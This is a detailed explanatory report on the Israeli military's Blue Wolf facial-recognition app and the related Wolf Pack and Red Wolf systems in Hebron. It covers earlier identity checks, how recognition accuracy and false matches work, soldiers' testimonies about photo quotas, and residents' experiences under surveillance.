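# Blue Wolf, the Israeli military's facial-recognition program in the West Bank

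## Identity checks in Hebron before Blue Wolf

Blue Wolf is a smartphone app that Israeli soldiers use to photograph Palestinians in the West Bank and look them up in a military database. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began using it around 2020. It became widely known in November 2021, when Elizabeth Dwoskin described it in The Washington Post, relying largely on former soldiers' accounts. The app draws on a much larger database called Wolf Pack, and a related system, Red Wolf, recognises faces at checkpoints. Much of what outsiders know about all three comes from Hebron, a city in the southern West Bank. Israel captured the West Bank in the 1967 war and has occupied it since.

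Soldiers in Hebron stopped residents and checked their identities long before they had the Blue Wolf app. They did so because of how Israel and the Palestinians divided the city.

### A divided city

Hebron and East Jerusalem are the only two cities in the occupied territories with Israeli settlements inside them, as Amnesty International notes in *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Hebron also has a shrine sacred to Jews, who call it the Tomb of the Patriarchs, and to Muslims, who call it the Ibrahimi Mosque. In 1994 a Jewish settler killed 29 Muslims praying there. On 17 January 1997, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the *Protocol Concerning the Redeployment in Hebron* (1997), which split the city into two zones.

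In H1, about 80 percent of the city, the Palestinian police took charge. In H2, which includes the Old City, the shrine and the settlements, Israel kept all powers over "internal security and public order". Civil powers in H2, such as issuing building permits, went to the Palestinian side, except where they concerned Israelis and their property.

Both sides also declared in the protocol that they wanted people to move through the whole city "without obstacles or barriers", and agreed that vehicles would return to Shuhada Street, once a main market street, within four months. But after the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel closed the street even to Palestinians on foot, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Like walking into a cage’* (2026).

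Part of the civil arrangement has since ended too. *Israel seizes powers over Hebron shrine from Palestinian Authority* (Aljamal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Israeli finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, announced that Israel had taken over planning and construction powers at the shrine and the nearby settlement. Smotrich presented this as the end of the 1997 agreement, but Israel's Foreign Ministry denied the same day that anyone had cancelled it. The dispute is about building powers, and the army has throughout kept the security powers in H2 on which the identity checks rest.

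Just before Blue Wolf arrived, about 33,000 Palestinians and 700 settlers lived in H2, according to *Dignity denied*, a report by the UN humanitarian office, OCHA. Later estimates put the number of settlers at 800 to 900. About 7,000 of the Palestinians lived in the streets closest to the settlements. In 2015, after a wave of attacks by Palestinians, mostly stabbings, the army had declared the core of that area a closed military zone and barred Palestinians who were not registered residents.

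Residents had to pass soldiers to leave this area for work, shopping or a doctor's visit. In 2019, OCHA counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints around it, among some 120 physical obstacles. Pupils could reach the three schools on the restricted streets only on foot and through at least one checkpoint. OHCHR (2024), the UN human rights office, described residents who crossed checkpoints several times a day for basic services even before the war that began in October 2023. Amnesty International says Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use the checkpoints.

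Besides staffing checkpoints, soldiers patrolled near many of the other schools, and in 2019 OCHA recorded 70 search-and-arrest operations in H2 homes. Soldiers arrested another 115 Palestinians that year outside planned operations, mostly at checkpoints or in the street, including 22 whom they accused of carrying a knife for an attack. The army had some reason to fear attacks on its soldiers. Of the five Palestinians whom Israeli forces killed in H2 in 2018 and 2019, four died during attacks or alleged attacks on soldiers. In 2019, OCHA recorded 47 settler attacks that injured Palestinians or damaged their property, and no Palestinian attacks that injured H2 settlers or damaged settler property.

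The density of checkpoints has grown since. By December 2025, H2, which covers a few neighbourhoods of Hebron, had 34 of the 89 West Bank checkpoints that soldiers staff around the clock, according to OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026).

### The check by telephone

Before Blue Wolf, soldiers on patrol had no records at hand to verify someone's identity. According to the anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend's *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023), a soldier would call an operations room, which passed the person's details to the brigade. The brigade then verified them with the District Coordination Office, the army's local liaison office for Palestinian affairs. The patrol could not let the person go until an answer came back. This took between twenty minutes and half an hour, during which armed soldiers stood guard over the pedestrian or motorist.

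Goodfriend's passage cites only a veteran's testimony to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of former Israeli soldiers that opposes the occupation. The half hour is therefore best read as an informed estimate, not a measured average. Even as an estimate, it implies that a patrol checking one person at a time for eight hours, and doing nothing else, could check at most about 16 to 24 people.

The method also could not identify a person by face. Soldiers made the checks by telephone, so they had to start with a name or identity number that the person gave them or that appeared on the person's card. When soldiers had only a picture of a face, they had to ask people whose it was. A 13-year-old whom OCHA calls Sa'ad crossed Checkpoint 160 twice a day on the way to and from school. A soldier there once showed him a photograph of a boy throwing stones and claimed that Sa'ad was the boy, which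 Sa'ad denied. The soldier then kept him for about two hours, showing him pictures of other children and asking for their names, until his father came.

### Cards, kiosks and cameras

Israel already had facial-recognition systems for Palestinians at the crossings into Israel, but not in Palestinian streets. The first was the Basel system. *Face Recognition Technology Chosen for Israeli Border* (1999) reports that a consortium led by the American company EDS won an Israeli Ministry of Defense contract for it in September 1999. Basel combined face recognition with hand geometry, the measured shape of a person's hand, and linked both to a smart card that a Palestinian worker would carry.

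The contract for the Basel biometric system dates from 1999, which is often given as the year the system began. SecureIDNews' *Why Israeli Security Chose RFID and Biometrics* (2003) gives January 2004 as the date for the military's installation of the system at Erez, the main crossing for workers from Gaza. The system later spread to West Bank checkpoints, where the computer company HP maintained it. The Israeli research group Who Profits learned this through a freedom of information request, which Maki republished in *HP Will Continue Maintaining Biometric System in the OPT* (2014). Goodfriend writes that by 2004 every Palestinian worker from the West Bank and Gaza held a biometric card.

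In 2019, the army announced face-scanning kiosks at the major crossings from the West Bank into Israel. Travellers scan an identity card and then show their face, and the system checks whether they have a permit to enter. At Qalandiya, between Ramallah and Jerusalem, workers had waited as long as two hours, according to an Associated Press report in the Manila Bulletin, *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings*. The kiosks may well have shortened that wait. Many labourers willingly gave their biometric data in return for faster passage, according to the version of the report in Israel Hayom (2019), while opponents objected that the investment cemented Israel's presence in the West Bank.

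The Israeli start-up AnyVision supplied the recognition software for the kiosks. Microsoft invested in AnyVision the same year. NBC and the Israeli business paper TheMarker then reported that the company was also helping the army build a network of face-scanning cameras inside the West Bank, and Microsoft later withdrew its investment. The army itself announced the kiosks, but the camera network became public through journalists.

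Goodfriend asked Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned much of the route of Israel's separation barrier, why the army wanted such systems. Tirza said that during the second intifada the army treated almost any single man between 17 and 25 as a possible terrorist and missed attackers who did not fit that profile. The promise of biometrics, he said, was "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". Tirza had by then founded a biometric surveillance company, so he had a commercial interest in the technology. But officers in Hebron made similar claims. In October 2020 the Israeli commander in the West Bank, Amit Cohen, called Hebron a "smart city" with sensors that could detect unusual activity in real time and quickly alert soldiers.

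The army called its network of cameras and radars across the city "Hebron Smart City". A 2020 article on the army's website presented it as a breakthrough that could "recognize any movement or unfamiliar noise". One former soldier told The Washington Post that the cameras could sometimes see into private homes. In the quarter near the shrine, cameras stood about every 300 feet, some on the roofs of Palestinian houses.

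In the passages that the Post quotes from the 2020 article, the army mentions detecting movement and noise but not recognising individual people. In a June 2021 recruitment brochure, it advertised sensors that could detect "the movement of wanted people", but the lines that the Post quotes do not mention faces. The claim that cameras at Hebron's checkpoints could identify Palestinians before they showed a card comes from former soldiers. That ability would be a real change from Basel and the kiosks because of how the software works.

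### How the software recognises a face, and how it errs

Facial-recognition software finds the face in a picture and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. Storing a template in a database with a name or identity number is called enrolment. When a camera later captures a face, the software computes a new template and scores its similarity to a stored one. The system's operator sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match.

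No threshold is free of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms that companies submit to it. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines a false positive as a match between two different people, and a false negative as a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives towards zero but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

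In one-to-one checking, a person claims an identity, for example by presenting a card, and the software compares their face with the single template on record for that identity. The kiosks are suited to this because they scan both a card and a face. In one-to-many identification, the software compares the face with every template in the database to find out who the person is, which requires neither a card nor the person's cooperation. Amnesty International regards one-to-many identification as mass surveillance and as incompatible with human rights law in any setting.

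One-to-many search also multiplies the chances of a mistake, since every enrolled face is another opportunity for a false match. To a first approximation:

expected false matches per search = number of faces in the database × false match rate

Take a hypothetical system, not any that the army is known to use, with a false match rate of one per million comparisons. That is the rate at which NIST's one-to-one results usually appear, for example in the figures that the vendor ROC (2025) published. A search through 30,000 faces, roughly the Palestinian population of H2, produces 0.03 false matches on average, or one in every 33 searches. A search through 3 million faces, closer to the population of the whole West Bank, produces 3. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 3 percent in the small database and 95 percent in the large one. (They are not quite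 independent. Siblings resemble each other.)

A false match does the most harm when the person being scanned is not in the database, because then every match is wrong. If the person is in the database, the true record will usually score highest, so a soldier who sees only the top result will usually see the right one. To bring the large database down to 0.03 false matches, the operator would need a false-match rate of one per hundred million, and the higher threshold would cause more missed matches.

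Good modern software can do that and still miss few people. NIST compares algorithms on one-to-many search with false positives held to three per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. On a database of 1.6 million faces, one of the sizes NIST uses, that is about two false matches per billion comparisons, some 500 times stricter than the hypothetical system. With false positives limited, software from the Japanese company NEC still missed only 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

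Later results look better still. *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, from Biometric Update, covers NIST's update of March 2025, in which the eleventh-placed algorithm put the right person first in 99.93 percent of searches matching webcam pictures against 1.6 million mugshots. That is a miss rate of 0.07 percent, though with no threshold applied. For the August 2025 report, Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gives ROC a miss rate just below "0.001 percent" on border photographs. This is so far below the other results that it is probably a proportion mislabeled as a percentage, which would make the rate just below 0.1 percent. In the newest round, of August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first on a database of 12 million people and had cut its errors on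 border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, but it gave no absolute error rates.

These results all come from the best algorithms, and often from good pictures. NIST (2020) traced most of the remaining errors on good portraits to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality, and warned that many algorithms on the market did far worse than the leaders. A photograph a soldier takes in the street of somebody who does not want to be photographed is harder to match than a visa photograph.

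How the Hebron systems compare with others in accuracy is unknown. The army has not published an accuracy figure or threshold for any of them, and Amnesty International could not establish with certainty which companies supply the software. When The Washington Post asked about the surveillance program in 2021, the army said it could not comment on its operational capabilities, and it did not respond to concerns about facial recognition. The Post noted that the technology's accuracy varied widely between systems. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a trade group for technology companies, has said that studies showing the technology to be inaccurate are overblown. That is a fair point about the leading algorithms in NIST's tests, but nobody outside the army can say whether the Hebron systems use one of them.

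## The Washington Post's report of November 2021 and how Blue Wolf worked

Elizabeth Dwoskin was The Washington Post's Silicon Valley correspondent when she began asking how much digital surveillance Israel carried out in the occupied territories. She said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology* that at first nobody in Israel could tell her, because the army makes sweeping claims of secrecy about its technology. The Post published her article on 8 November 2021, and the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reprinted it.

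### Six soldiers and a screenshot

Dwoskin learned about the app mostly from six recently discharged soldiers. All six had spoken to Breaking the Silence, and these accounts later reached the Post. Dwoskin also interviewed two of the six herself, and the paper obtained a screenshot of the app. In Hebron, she spoke to Palestinian residents, four of whom said the army had not told people about the monitoring there.

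The Washington Post also had an army recruitment brochure from June 2021, the army's only known reference to the technology at the time of the report. In it, the army invited soldiers to join "a new platoon" that "will turn you into a Blue Wolf". In the lines the Post quotes, "Blue Wolf" refers to a soldier, and the equipment is smart cameras and sensors. These lines confirm the name but don't mention a phone.

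The soldiers asked for anonymity because they feared social and professional repercussions. One of them, who had served in an intelligence unit, said she came forward because the surveillance in Hebron was a "total violation of privacy of an entire people".

Soldiers who had served in Hebron founded Breaking the Silence in 2004, and it states openly that it works to end the occupation. It says it has taken testimony from more than 1,400 soldiers, and that it checks the facts with other eyewitnesses or against the archives of other human-rights organisations before publishing. NGO Monitor's hostile profile, *Breaking the Silence (Shovrim Shtika)*, accuses the group of making charges based on "anonymous and unverifiable hearsay". *Why All the Hate Toward Breaking the Silence?* (2015), a defence of the group on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, says nobody had found a serious error in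 its published testimonies in 11 years, but it appeared five years before the first Blue Wolf testimonies. The soldiers have reasons to hide their names. In 2016, Index on Censorship reports, Israeli politicians, including the prime minister and defence minister, led attempts to force the group to identify an anonymous witness.

An organisation with this aim has a motive to publish the most damaging accounts, and outsiders cannot question the witnesses. But the Post did not rely on the group alone. Five soldiers and the screenshot support the newspaper's description of what the app displays.

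The coverage that followed added less evidence than its volume suggests. On 9 November, Simon (2021) reported for the news agency AFP that Ori Givati, the advocacy director of Breaking the Silence, had based his description of the app on testimony from six soldiers. These were probably the same six soldiers.

### One use of the app

The fullest account of a stop comes from a first sergeant in the Nahal Brigade's 50th Battalion, who served in Hebron in 2020 and later spoke to Breaking the Silence. The sergeant carried a Galaxy phone on patrol. When stopping someone, the sergeant opened the app, said good morning, asked for an identity card, entered the identity number, then photographed the card and the person's face. The soldiers who spoke to the Post said they uploaded the photographs through the app. If the app found an existing profile, it flashed a colour indicating what the soldier should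 do.

A lieutenant in the Civil Administration, the military body that handles permits for West Bank Palestinians, described a quicker version to Breaking the Silence in 2021. Soldiers scanned the barcode on a Palestinian's smart card, or the person's face if they had only an ordinary identity card. The lieutenant, who considered the app a clear improvement, also gave the half-hour estimate for the old telephone check.

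The lieutenant gave an example from Gush Etzion Junction, a West Bank crossroads where there had been three attempted stabbings in three months. A Palestinian was walking from a supermarket to a traffic circle to get a lift. A platoon commander without Blue Wolf held him at gunpoint while waiting to hear whether the man could pass. With the app, the commander could have checked on the spot.

Accounts of the colours differ slightly:

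| Result | The Washington Post | Simon | Goodfriend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Allow to pass | Free to go | Let go |
| Yellow | Detain | Detain and consult a superior | Delay |
| Red | Arrest immediately | Arrest | Detain |
| No result | Not described | Collect more data | Not described |

The disagreement over "detain" is probably about wording, since the English word covers both a short roadside hold and an arrest. A first sergeant quoted by Amnesty International, also from Hebron in 2020, listed the app's options as "detain, arrest, release" and did not mention colours. A soldier told Breaking the Silence that at the checkpoints, where soldiers used Red Wolf, yellow meant an unidentified person.

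The missing result mattered most to how the database grew. Givati explained to Simon that it meant the person was not yet in the system, and the soldier then had to collect their details. The next soldier to stop the same person would get a result.

### Wolf Pack and White Wolf

The Post's description of Wolf Pack, the larger database behind the app, comes from one former soldier who knew it personally and called it "Facebook for Palestinians". The soldier said it contains profiles of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. Soldiers can open it only on desktop computers in more secure places, according to the same source.

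Amnesty International, which interviewed a former soldier on the staff of Breaking the Silence, also lists home addresses, permits, number plates and whether the person is wanted by the authorities. It reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, shares and controls the information and has a say in whom soldiers should arrest. When soldiers phoned in to check someone, operators looked the person up in Wolf Pack.

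Accounts differ on how much of this the phone shows. The soldier who knew Wolf Pack said that Blue Wolf uses a pared-down version of it. Amnesty writes that the app gives "instant access" to the information in Wolf Pack, which sounds like all of it. Middle East Eye's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shift until 50 Palestinians are added* lists identity number, age, gender, address, vehicle registration, contacts and permission to work in Israel. But the lieutenant told Breaking the Silence that a soldier sees only whether the person has permits or restrictions. These accounts can all be true if the app stores more than it displays, or if different users see different things. "Pared-down" is the safest description, because it comes from a soldier who knew the larger database.

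The army probably sent soldiers out to take more photographs because Wolf Pack lacked usable ones of some people. The Nahal sergeant told Breaking the Silence that before an arrest, soldiers would enter the wanted person's name and identity number in Blue Wolf to see a picture. But someone who had never passed a checkpoint or a camera might have no picture on file, and then, the sergeant said, "you don't know who you're looking for".

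Security volunteers in settlements use a separate app, White Wolf, to scan a Palestinian's identity card before the person enters, for example to work in construction, although settlers have no authority to detain anyone, according to the Post. The army acknowledged the app in a right-wing Israeli publication in 2019. The lieutenant who spoke to Breaking the Silence said Border Police at crossings also use it. The app shows whether someone has a work permit or a restriction. It also shows which body imposed a restriction (the Shin Bet, the police or the army), but not why.

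### The photography drive of 2020

In 2020 the army had soldiers in Hebron photograph as many Palestinians as they could. One soldier the Post interviewed did this with an old army smartphone on daily missions that often lasted eight hours. The Nahal sergeant remembered the goal of a patrol as "Collect ten faces. Collect ten matches with Blue Wolf." The soldiers used "match" to mean a photograph of a face paired with an identity number. (Some English accounts use "pairings", and Haaretz's *Have You Heard About Blue Wolf?* (2021), an opinion piece, uses "adherence", probably for the same Hebrew term.) Another veteran, quoted by Goodfriend, described officers asking for at least twenty matches before a guard shift.

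The soldiers did not need to suspect the people they photographed for the database. "The point was to take photos," the same veteran said. *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank* (Levy, 2021), an article in the daily Israel Hayom, instead presented Blue Wolf as a way to flag terrorist activity in real time. The app may help with that once a wanted person is in the database.

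Goodfriend writes that the army needed the photographs to refine Blue Wolf's algorithms. The soldiers, however, describe enrolment, which makes one more person findable without requiring any change to the recognition software. The army or a contractor may also have used the pictures to train the software, but the soldiers' accounts do not show this.

Commanders turned the work into a contest. Former soldiers told the Post that units across the West Bank competed for prizes such as a night off. In Goodfriend's account, one reward was a movie night off base. The app ranked units by the number of faces they had captured, according to two soldiers whose testimonies Amnesty International received. The highest count appears to have been above 1,000 faces a week.

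The Post reported that a unit took hundreds of photographs a week, but one former soldier said his unit's target was at least 1,500, or about 214 a day. At the telephone method's rate of 16 to 24 checks per patrol, that would have kept roughly 9 to 13 patrols busy all day. At ten to twenty matches per patrol, the target would take 75 to 150 patrols a week. Whether that was realistic depends on the size of the unit, which the Post does not give.

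A unit that met the target would take 33,000 photographs in 22 weeks, one for every Palestinian in H2. If its soldiers photographed only men and boys, they would have photographed all of them in about 11 weeks. Both figures assume that soldiers never photographed anyone twice. That is unlikely because residents pass the same checkpoints every day, so the number of uploads is probably higher than the number of people photographed.

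The Post puts the number of people the soldiers photographed at a minimum of "well into the thousands" and gives no exact total. The Times of Israel's *IDF building facial recognition database of Palestinians in Hebron* turned this minimum into an estimate of "several thousand", and the interviewer for WNYC Studios spoke of "tens of thousands", both without new evidence. Goodfriend infers from the weekly target that each soldier had to photograph at least fifty people per shift, but her source for this is a report on a separate quota from 2022.

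By November 2021 the drive had slowed, one former soldier told the Post, though troops still used the app to identify people.

### Whether people could refuse

The soldiers gave different accounts of how people reacted. One told the Post that children tended to pose for the camera, while elderly people, especially older women, often resisted. He said forcing them had been traumatic for him. The Nahal sergeant told Breaking the Silence that nobody had ever refused, explaining, "They can't say no." The sergeant also said that soldiers photographed women's identity cards but not the women themselves, and described personally leaving alone shopkeepers at work and old women sitting outside their houses.

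Goodfriend quotes a third veteran, who described four armed soldiers facing people who said they were unwilling to be photographed. The veteran said an assertive squad commander would photograph them anyway.

These accounts are compatible if patrols behaved differently, and the sergeant suggests they did, since the commander on the spot decided whom to photograph. Some squads probably spared women while others forced them to be photographed. A lack of open refusals is weak evidence of consent when the person asking has a rifle and the power to detain. The sergeant did not think people necessarily knew why the soldiers wanted their picture.

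The sergeant also did not believe the explanation given to the soldiers, that the photographs would make checks easier for both sides. The sergeant had passed it on to them but later called it a lie, saying that the army wanted people in its system "for control". The lieutenant's account of Gush Etzion Junction suggests that the app could still make a check easier, so the army could have built the database for control and also shortened some people's wait.

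### Searching by face or by number

The procedure the Nahal sergeant described does not require face recognition. The soldier enters a number, the app finds the matching file, and the new photograph goes into it. Scanning a barcode works the same way. This kind of lookup can fail if the soldier mistypes a digit or the file is wrong, but it cannot confuse two strangers who look alike, as searching by face alone (one-to-many identification) can.

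The clearest evidence that soldiers could search by face comes from the lieutenant, who told Breaking the Silence that they scanned "the physical face" of a person without a smart card. Dwoskin likewise told WNYC Studios that a profile came up when an uploaded photograph matched one already in Blue Wolf. An activist in Hebron told Amnesty International that soldiers scan residents' faces with their phones and then suddenly behave differently, but the activist could not see how the app found the file.

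The accounts are harder to interpret because soldiers can use "match" to mean that they paired a face with a number themselves, rather than that the app recognised the face. Amnesty acknowledges that Israeli forces have not officially confirmed using facial recognition, but considers the testimonies and press reports ample evidence that they do.

The app could most likely search by face, but soldiers who had a person's ID card often did not need to use that function. None of these accounts covers how often soldiers relied on the face alone, or how often the app then named the wrong person.

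### When it began and who built it

Reported dates for the app's introduction range from 2019 to October 2020. The Post wrote in November 2021 that the army had rolled out the "surveillance initiative" over the previous two years, which would put the start in late 2019. But the initiative included the cameras in Hebron as well as the phones, so that date does not establish when the app was introduced. Levy, summarizing the passage, wrote that a "Blue Wolf" initiative had begun two years earlier, which conflates the app with the wider initiative.

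Goodfriend writes in one place that the army introduced the app "as early as 2020" and in another that the army launched the app in October 2020. For the October passage, she cites an Israel Hayom article that, judging by its title, is about the Hebron Smart City cameras. If the October date is right, the whole 2020 photography drive took place in the last 13 weeks of the year. That is possible, but a unit with a target of 1,500 photographs a week would then have taken at most about 20,000 before January.

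Later recollections also leave it unclear when soldiers began using the app. The lieutenant said in 2021 that soldiers were still making checks by telephone a year earlier. Amnesty International prints the activist's statement about phones in every soldier's hands twice, once with the date 2021 and once with 2022. The app may well have reached different units at different times. The firmest date is 2020, the year Breaking the Silence gives for the testimonies of soldiers who used Blue Wolf in Hebron.

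No source establishes who built the app. The Post mentions AnyVision, which made the kiosks' software, but does not link it to Blue Wolf. Goodfriend refers to private companies working under contract with Israeli intelligence units, but does not say which, if any, worked on the app.

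## The army's response, the 2022 quota and the effect on residents

When The Washington Post asked about the surveillance program in 2021, the army said in a short statement that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of "efforts to improve the quality of life for the Palestinian population". It would not discuss its capabilities.

The army does not mention Blue Wolf in the lines the Post quotes. Levy wrote in Israel Hayom the next day that the army said deploying the system was part of the war on terror, which would amount to confirming it. But Levy does not put the words about deploying a system in quotation marks, so they are probably a paraphrase.

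The army also did not say how many people soldiers had photographed, how long it keeps the pictures, how often the app misidentifies people, or what law lets soldiers photograph someone they do not suspect of anything.

The army was more forthcoming with its own soldiers. Naharnet's *Palestinian Kids Lined Up for Photo in Israeli Raid* quotes a June 2021 post on the army's website in which a battalion commander, Uriel Malka, said the goal was for every fighter and commander in the field to know how to operate the new systems. This is probably the recruitment brochure that the Post found, since the lines about cameras and sensors are nearly the same. When Amnesty International published its report in 2023, the army again replied briefly, saying that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition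 to track Palestinians*.

### The security case

The army has not defended Blue Wolf in detail, so the strongest arguments for it come from soldiers, the army's claims about its cameras in Hebron, and the retired general Dany Tirza.

The app is faster than the telephone check it replaces, which spares residents a long wait and soldiers a long spell in the open. According to Amnesty International, the army says the Hebron cameras also let soldiers respond to incidents and identify people faster and at lower cost. Photographs also make it less likely that an arrest team takes a wanted man's brother by mistake.

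Tirza goes further, arguing that if software can identify wanted people, soldiers have less reason to strip-search, question and detain everyone else who fits a profile, as they did during and after the second intifada. Tirza told Goodfriend in February 2022 that the aim was "to fish the wanted, the suspicious people, from the crowds" and to minimise humiliation. Israeli politicians were then promoting a similar idea, "shrinking the conflict", which meant reducing friction with Palestinians without ending military rule.

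The army cut back one intrusive practice partly because of technology. For years soldiers had entered the homes of Palestinians they did not suspect of any offence, usually at night, to record who lived there and how the rooms were laid out. The army called this "mapping". Three Israeli human-rights groups counted an average of 250 raids a month. In June 2021 the head of the army's Central Command, Tamir Yadai, ordered an end to mapping in all but exceptional circumstances. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israeli army ends home raids in Palestinian areas aimed at gathering intelligence* attributes the decision partly to pressure from activists and partly to new technology that allowed surveillance without entering a building. Yadai had also concluded that the raids disrupted Palestinians' lives more than they deterred attacks.

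The army told Yesh Din, one of the groups, in a letter that the raids had served an intelligence purpose and "were not random operations", according to *Israel to Halt Nighttime 'Mapping' of Palestinian Homes* (2021). Senior officers would have to approve any future raids. None of these accounts names Blue Wolf as the technology involved, but the order shows that a commander could accept the argument and act on it.

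There is much less evidence that the technology catches wanted people. Tirza's company, Yozmot, works with the start-up Corsight AI to sell body cameras with facial recognition to police forces and armies. When Goodfriend pressed him for specific examples of what biometrics had achieved, he answered in general terms. Neither he nor the army said how many arrests the technology had led to or how many attacks it had prevented.

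A soldier who staffed a checkpoint equipped with Red Wolf told Breaking the Silence that the system never flagged a wanted person there. The soldier said wanted people "are not idiots" and used other ways through. This is one soldier's experience, and a checkpoint still restricts wanted people when they avoid it. The soldier also said that recognising faces made the check shorter for Palestinians "in theory".

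### More stops to fill the database

Tirza's promise to "leave everyone else alone" conflicts with how the army built the database. The opinion piece in Haaretz describes patrols detaining Palestinians to photograph them, so the drive added stops that soldiers would otherwise have had no reason to make.

A defender of the program could answer that the stops would save residents time later. If photographing someone takes two minutes and each later check is 25 minutes shorter than it was by telephone, one shortened check makes up for about twelve photographs. Counting only residents' waiting time, the drive could soon have saved more minutes than it took.

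Most of the time saved during checks probably comes from looking people up by identity number or barcode, which works without a photo on file. The photo matters when someone has no card or shows another person's card, or when soldiers are going to arrest someone. The army could therefore have given residents most of the benefit of shorter checks without the photography drive. Shorter checks also take less of a patrol's time, which makes it easier to stop more people.

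The collecting continued after the 2020 drive. On 24 March 2022, Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names* reported a new quota. Commanders in the West Bank had told soldiers to enter the details and photographs of at least 50 Palestinians in Blue Wolf on every shift at a checkpoint or guard post, and that they could not leave until they met the quota.

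If a shift lasts eight hours, 50 entries means about one every ten minutes, two to three times as many as a patrol could have checked by telephone. A post with three shifts a day would make 150 entries a day, or 1,050 a week. If only new people counted, a post used by the same 2,000 people would run out of new people in about two weeks. Haaretz does not say whether repeats counted, but the Red Wolf soldier described a competition within a battalion over who entered the most new names.

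A group of combat soldiers who had just begun a deployment in the West Bank protested to their commanders about the quota. One told Haaretz that it made expanding the database their main mission, ahead of protecting the public. Some also felt that adding Palestinians to the database went against their conscience. The commanders replied by repeating the order in a message. The soldiers said the quota came from a contest within Central Command over who could upload the most, and that their commanders wanted to impress the command's senior officers.

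The complaint about protecting the public is more damaging to the army because it holds even for someone who accepts the army's purpose. A soldier who has to photograph 50 people before going home has a reason to choose those who are easiest to photograph, who are unlikely to be the people the army is looking for.

Haaretz relied on unnamed soldiers and did not say how many units had the quota. However, the army did not deny the quota. It said it could not discuss its "operational and intelligence capabilities" and that its security activity included efforts to reduce harm to Palestinians' "fabric of life".

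### Life under the cameras

Goodfriend's work is the most detailed study of how residents experienced the new systems. She did 24 months of fieldwork in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem, Hebron and Ramallah for a doctoral dissertation. Her article draws on interviews from 2021 and 2022 with Hebron residents and Israeli military personnel, and on testimonies to Breaking the Silence.

A mother of six whom Goodfriend calls Samira lives in a tall house above the shrine. In early 2021 the army put cameras on her roof, which soldiers can reach only by going through her front door and living room and up the stairs. They came back whenever a power cut or bad weather knocked the cameras out, and whenever the software needed updating. Once, when nobody was home, they took the door off its hinges. Samira said soldiers had also entered the house before the cameras were installed, "but only every so often". She now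 keeps her hijab on even when alone indoors, and she hesitates to go out in case soldiers come. When her son complained to the Israeli authorities, they told him the visits were necessary.

A few hundred metres away, soldiers cut down an oak that had screened the patio of a woman whom Goodfriend calls Amahl, and put up a post with a camera facing her front door. Her son hung a tarpaulin to block the view, but the army took it down the next day. Amahl no longer goes onto the patio without a scarf and feels watched even in her bedroom. Her neighbours passed on rumours that the army could see through walls. The rumours may well be wrong, but residents could not check them, and people who believe them will still change their behaviour.

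Yaser Abu Markhyah, a father of four who lives near the shrine, gave the Post a similar account in October 2021. He no longer let his children play in front of the house, and relatives from less closely watched districts avoided visiting. He said his six-year-old daughter once dropped a teaspoon from the roof terrace into a street that looked empty. Soldiers soon arrived and told him he would be cited for throwing stones.

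These accounts come from a handful of households in the most heavily watched part of Hebron, and neither Goodfriend nor the Post surveyed residents to see how common such experiences are. The witnesses are also not fully independent of each other, because Issa Amro, an activist who opposes the settlements, introduced Goodfriend to Samira and had helped the Post and Breaking the Silence publicise Blue Wolf. Still, the accounts are specific, and the army could have disputed them.

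Goodfriend uses the name Blue Wolf for both the cameras and the phones. Most of what Samira, Amahl and Abu Markhyah describe involves fixed cameras and would have happened without the app. But Amahl also worries, when her children are late home from school, that soldiers have stopped them, photographed them with a phone and arrested them.

Amro told Goodfriend that soldiers had held minors for hours because they refused to be photographed, though the Nahal sergeant knew of no refusals. Amro also alleged that Blue Wolf identified a 13-year-old girl as a security threat while she was on her way home from school, apparently in 2021, and that the army detained her for five hours.

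Amro is the only source for this case, and Goodfriend gives no name, date, document or reply from the army. Even if his account is accurate, the cause could have been a false match between two faces, a mistyped number, an error in the girl's file, or a rating the army had given her on purpose. The difference hardly matters to a girl held for five hours, but only a false match would be a failure of facial recognition that better software would fix.

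### The children on the balcony

On 3 September 2021, soldiers entered the Dana family's home in Hebron at night and had the parents wake their children. Common Dreams' *Morally Repugnant Video Shows Israeli Troops Waking Photographing Palestinian Kids* (2021) gives the date. The house is in H1, where the Palestinian police are in charge, according to Haaretz's *‘Say cheese’*. The soldiers lined up 13 children, all in kindergarten or the first years of elementary school. An officer told the children to "say cheese" and photographed them with a phone. Several were crying. An activist from the Israeli human-rights group B'Tselem filmed the scene, and the group released the video on 17 November, nine days after the Post's article.

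The army said that Palestinians had thrown stones from the house at a nearby settlement and that the officer took the picture to identify the stone-throwers. It called his conduct improper and reprimanded him. It did not say which of his actions had broken the rules, or why identifying the stone-throwers required photographing small children. It also declined to answer questions about the surveillance technology, Naharnet reported.

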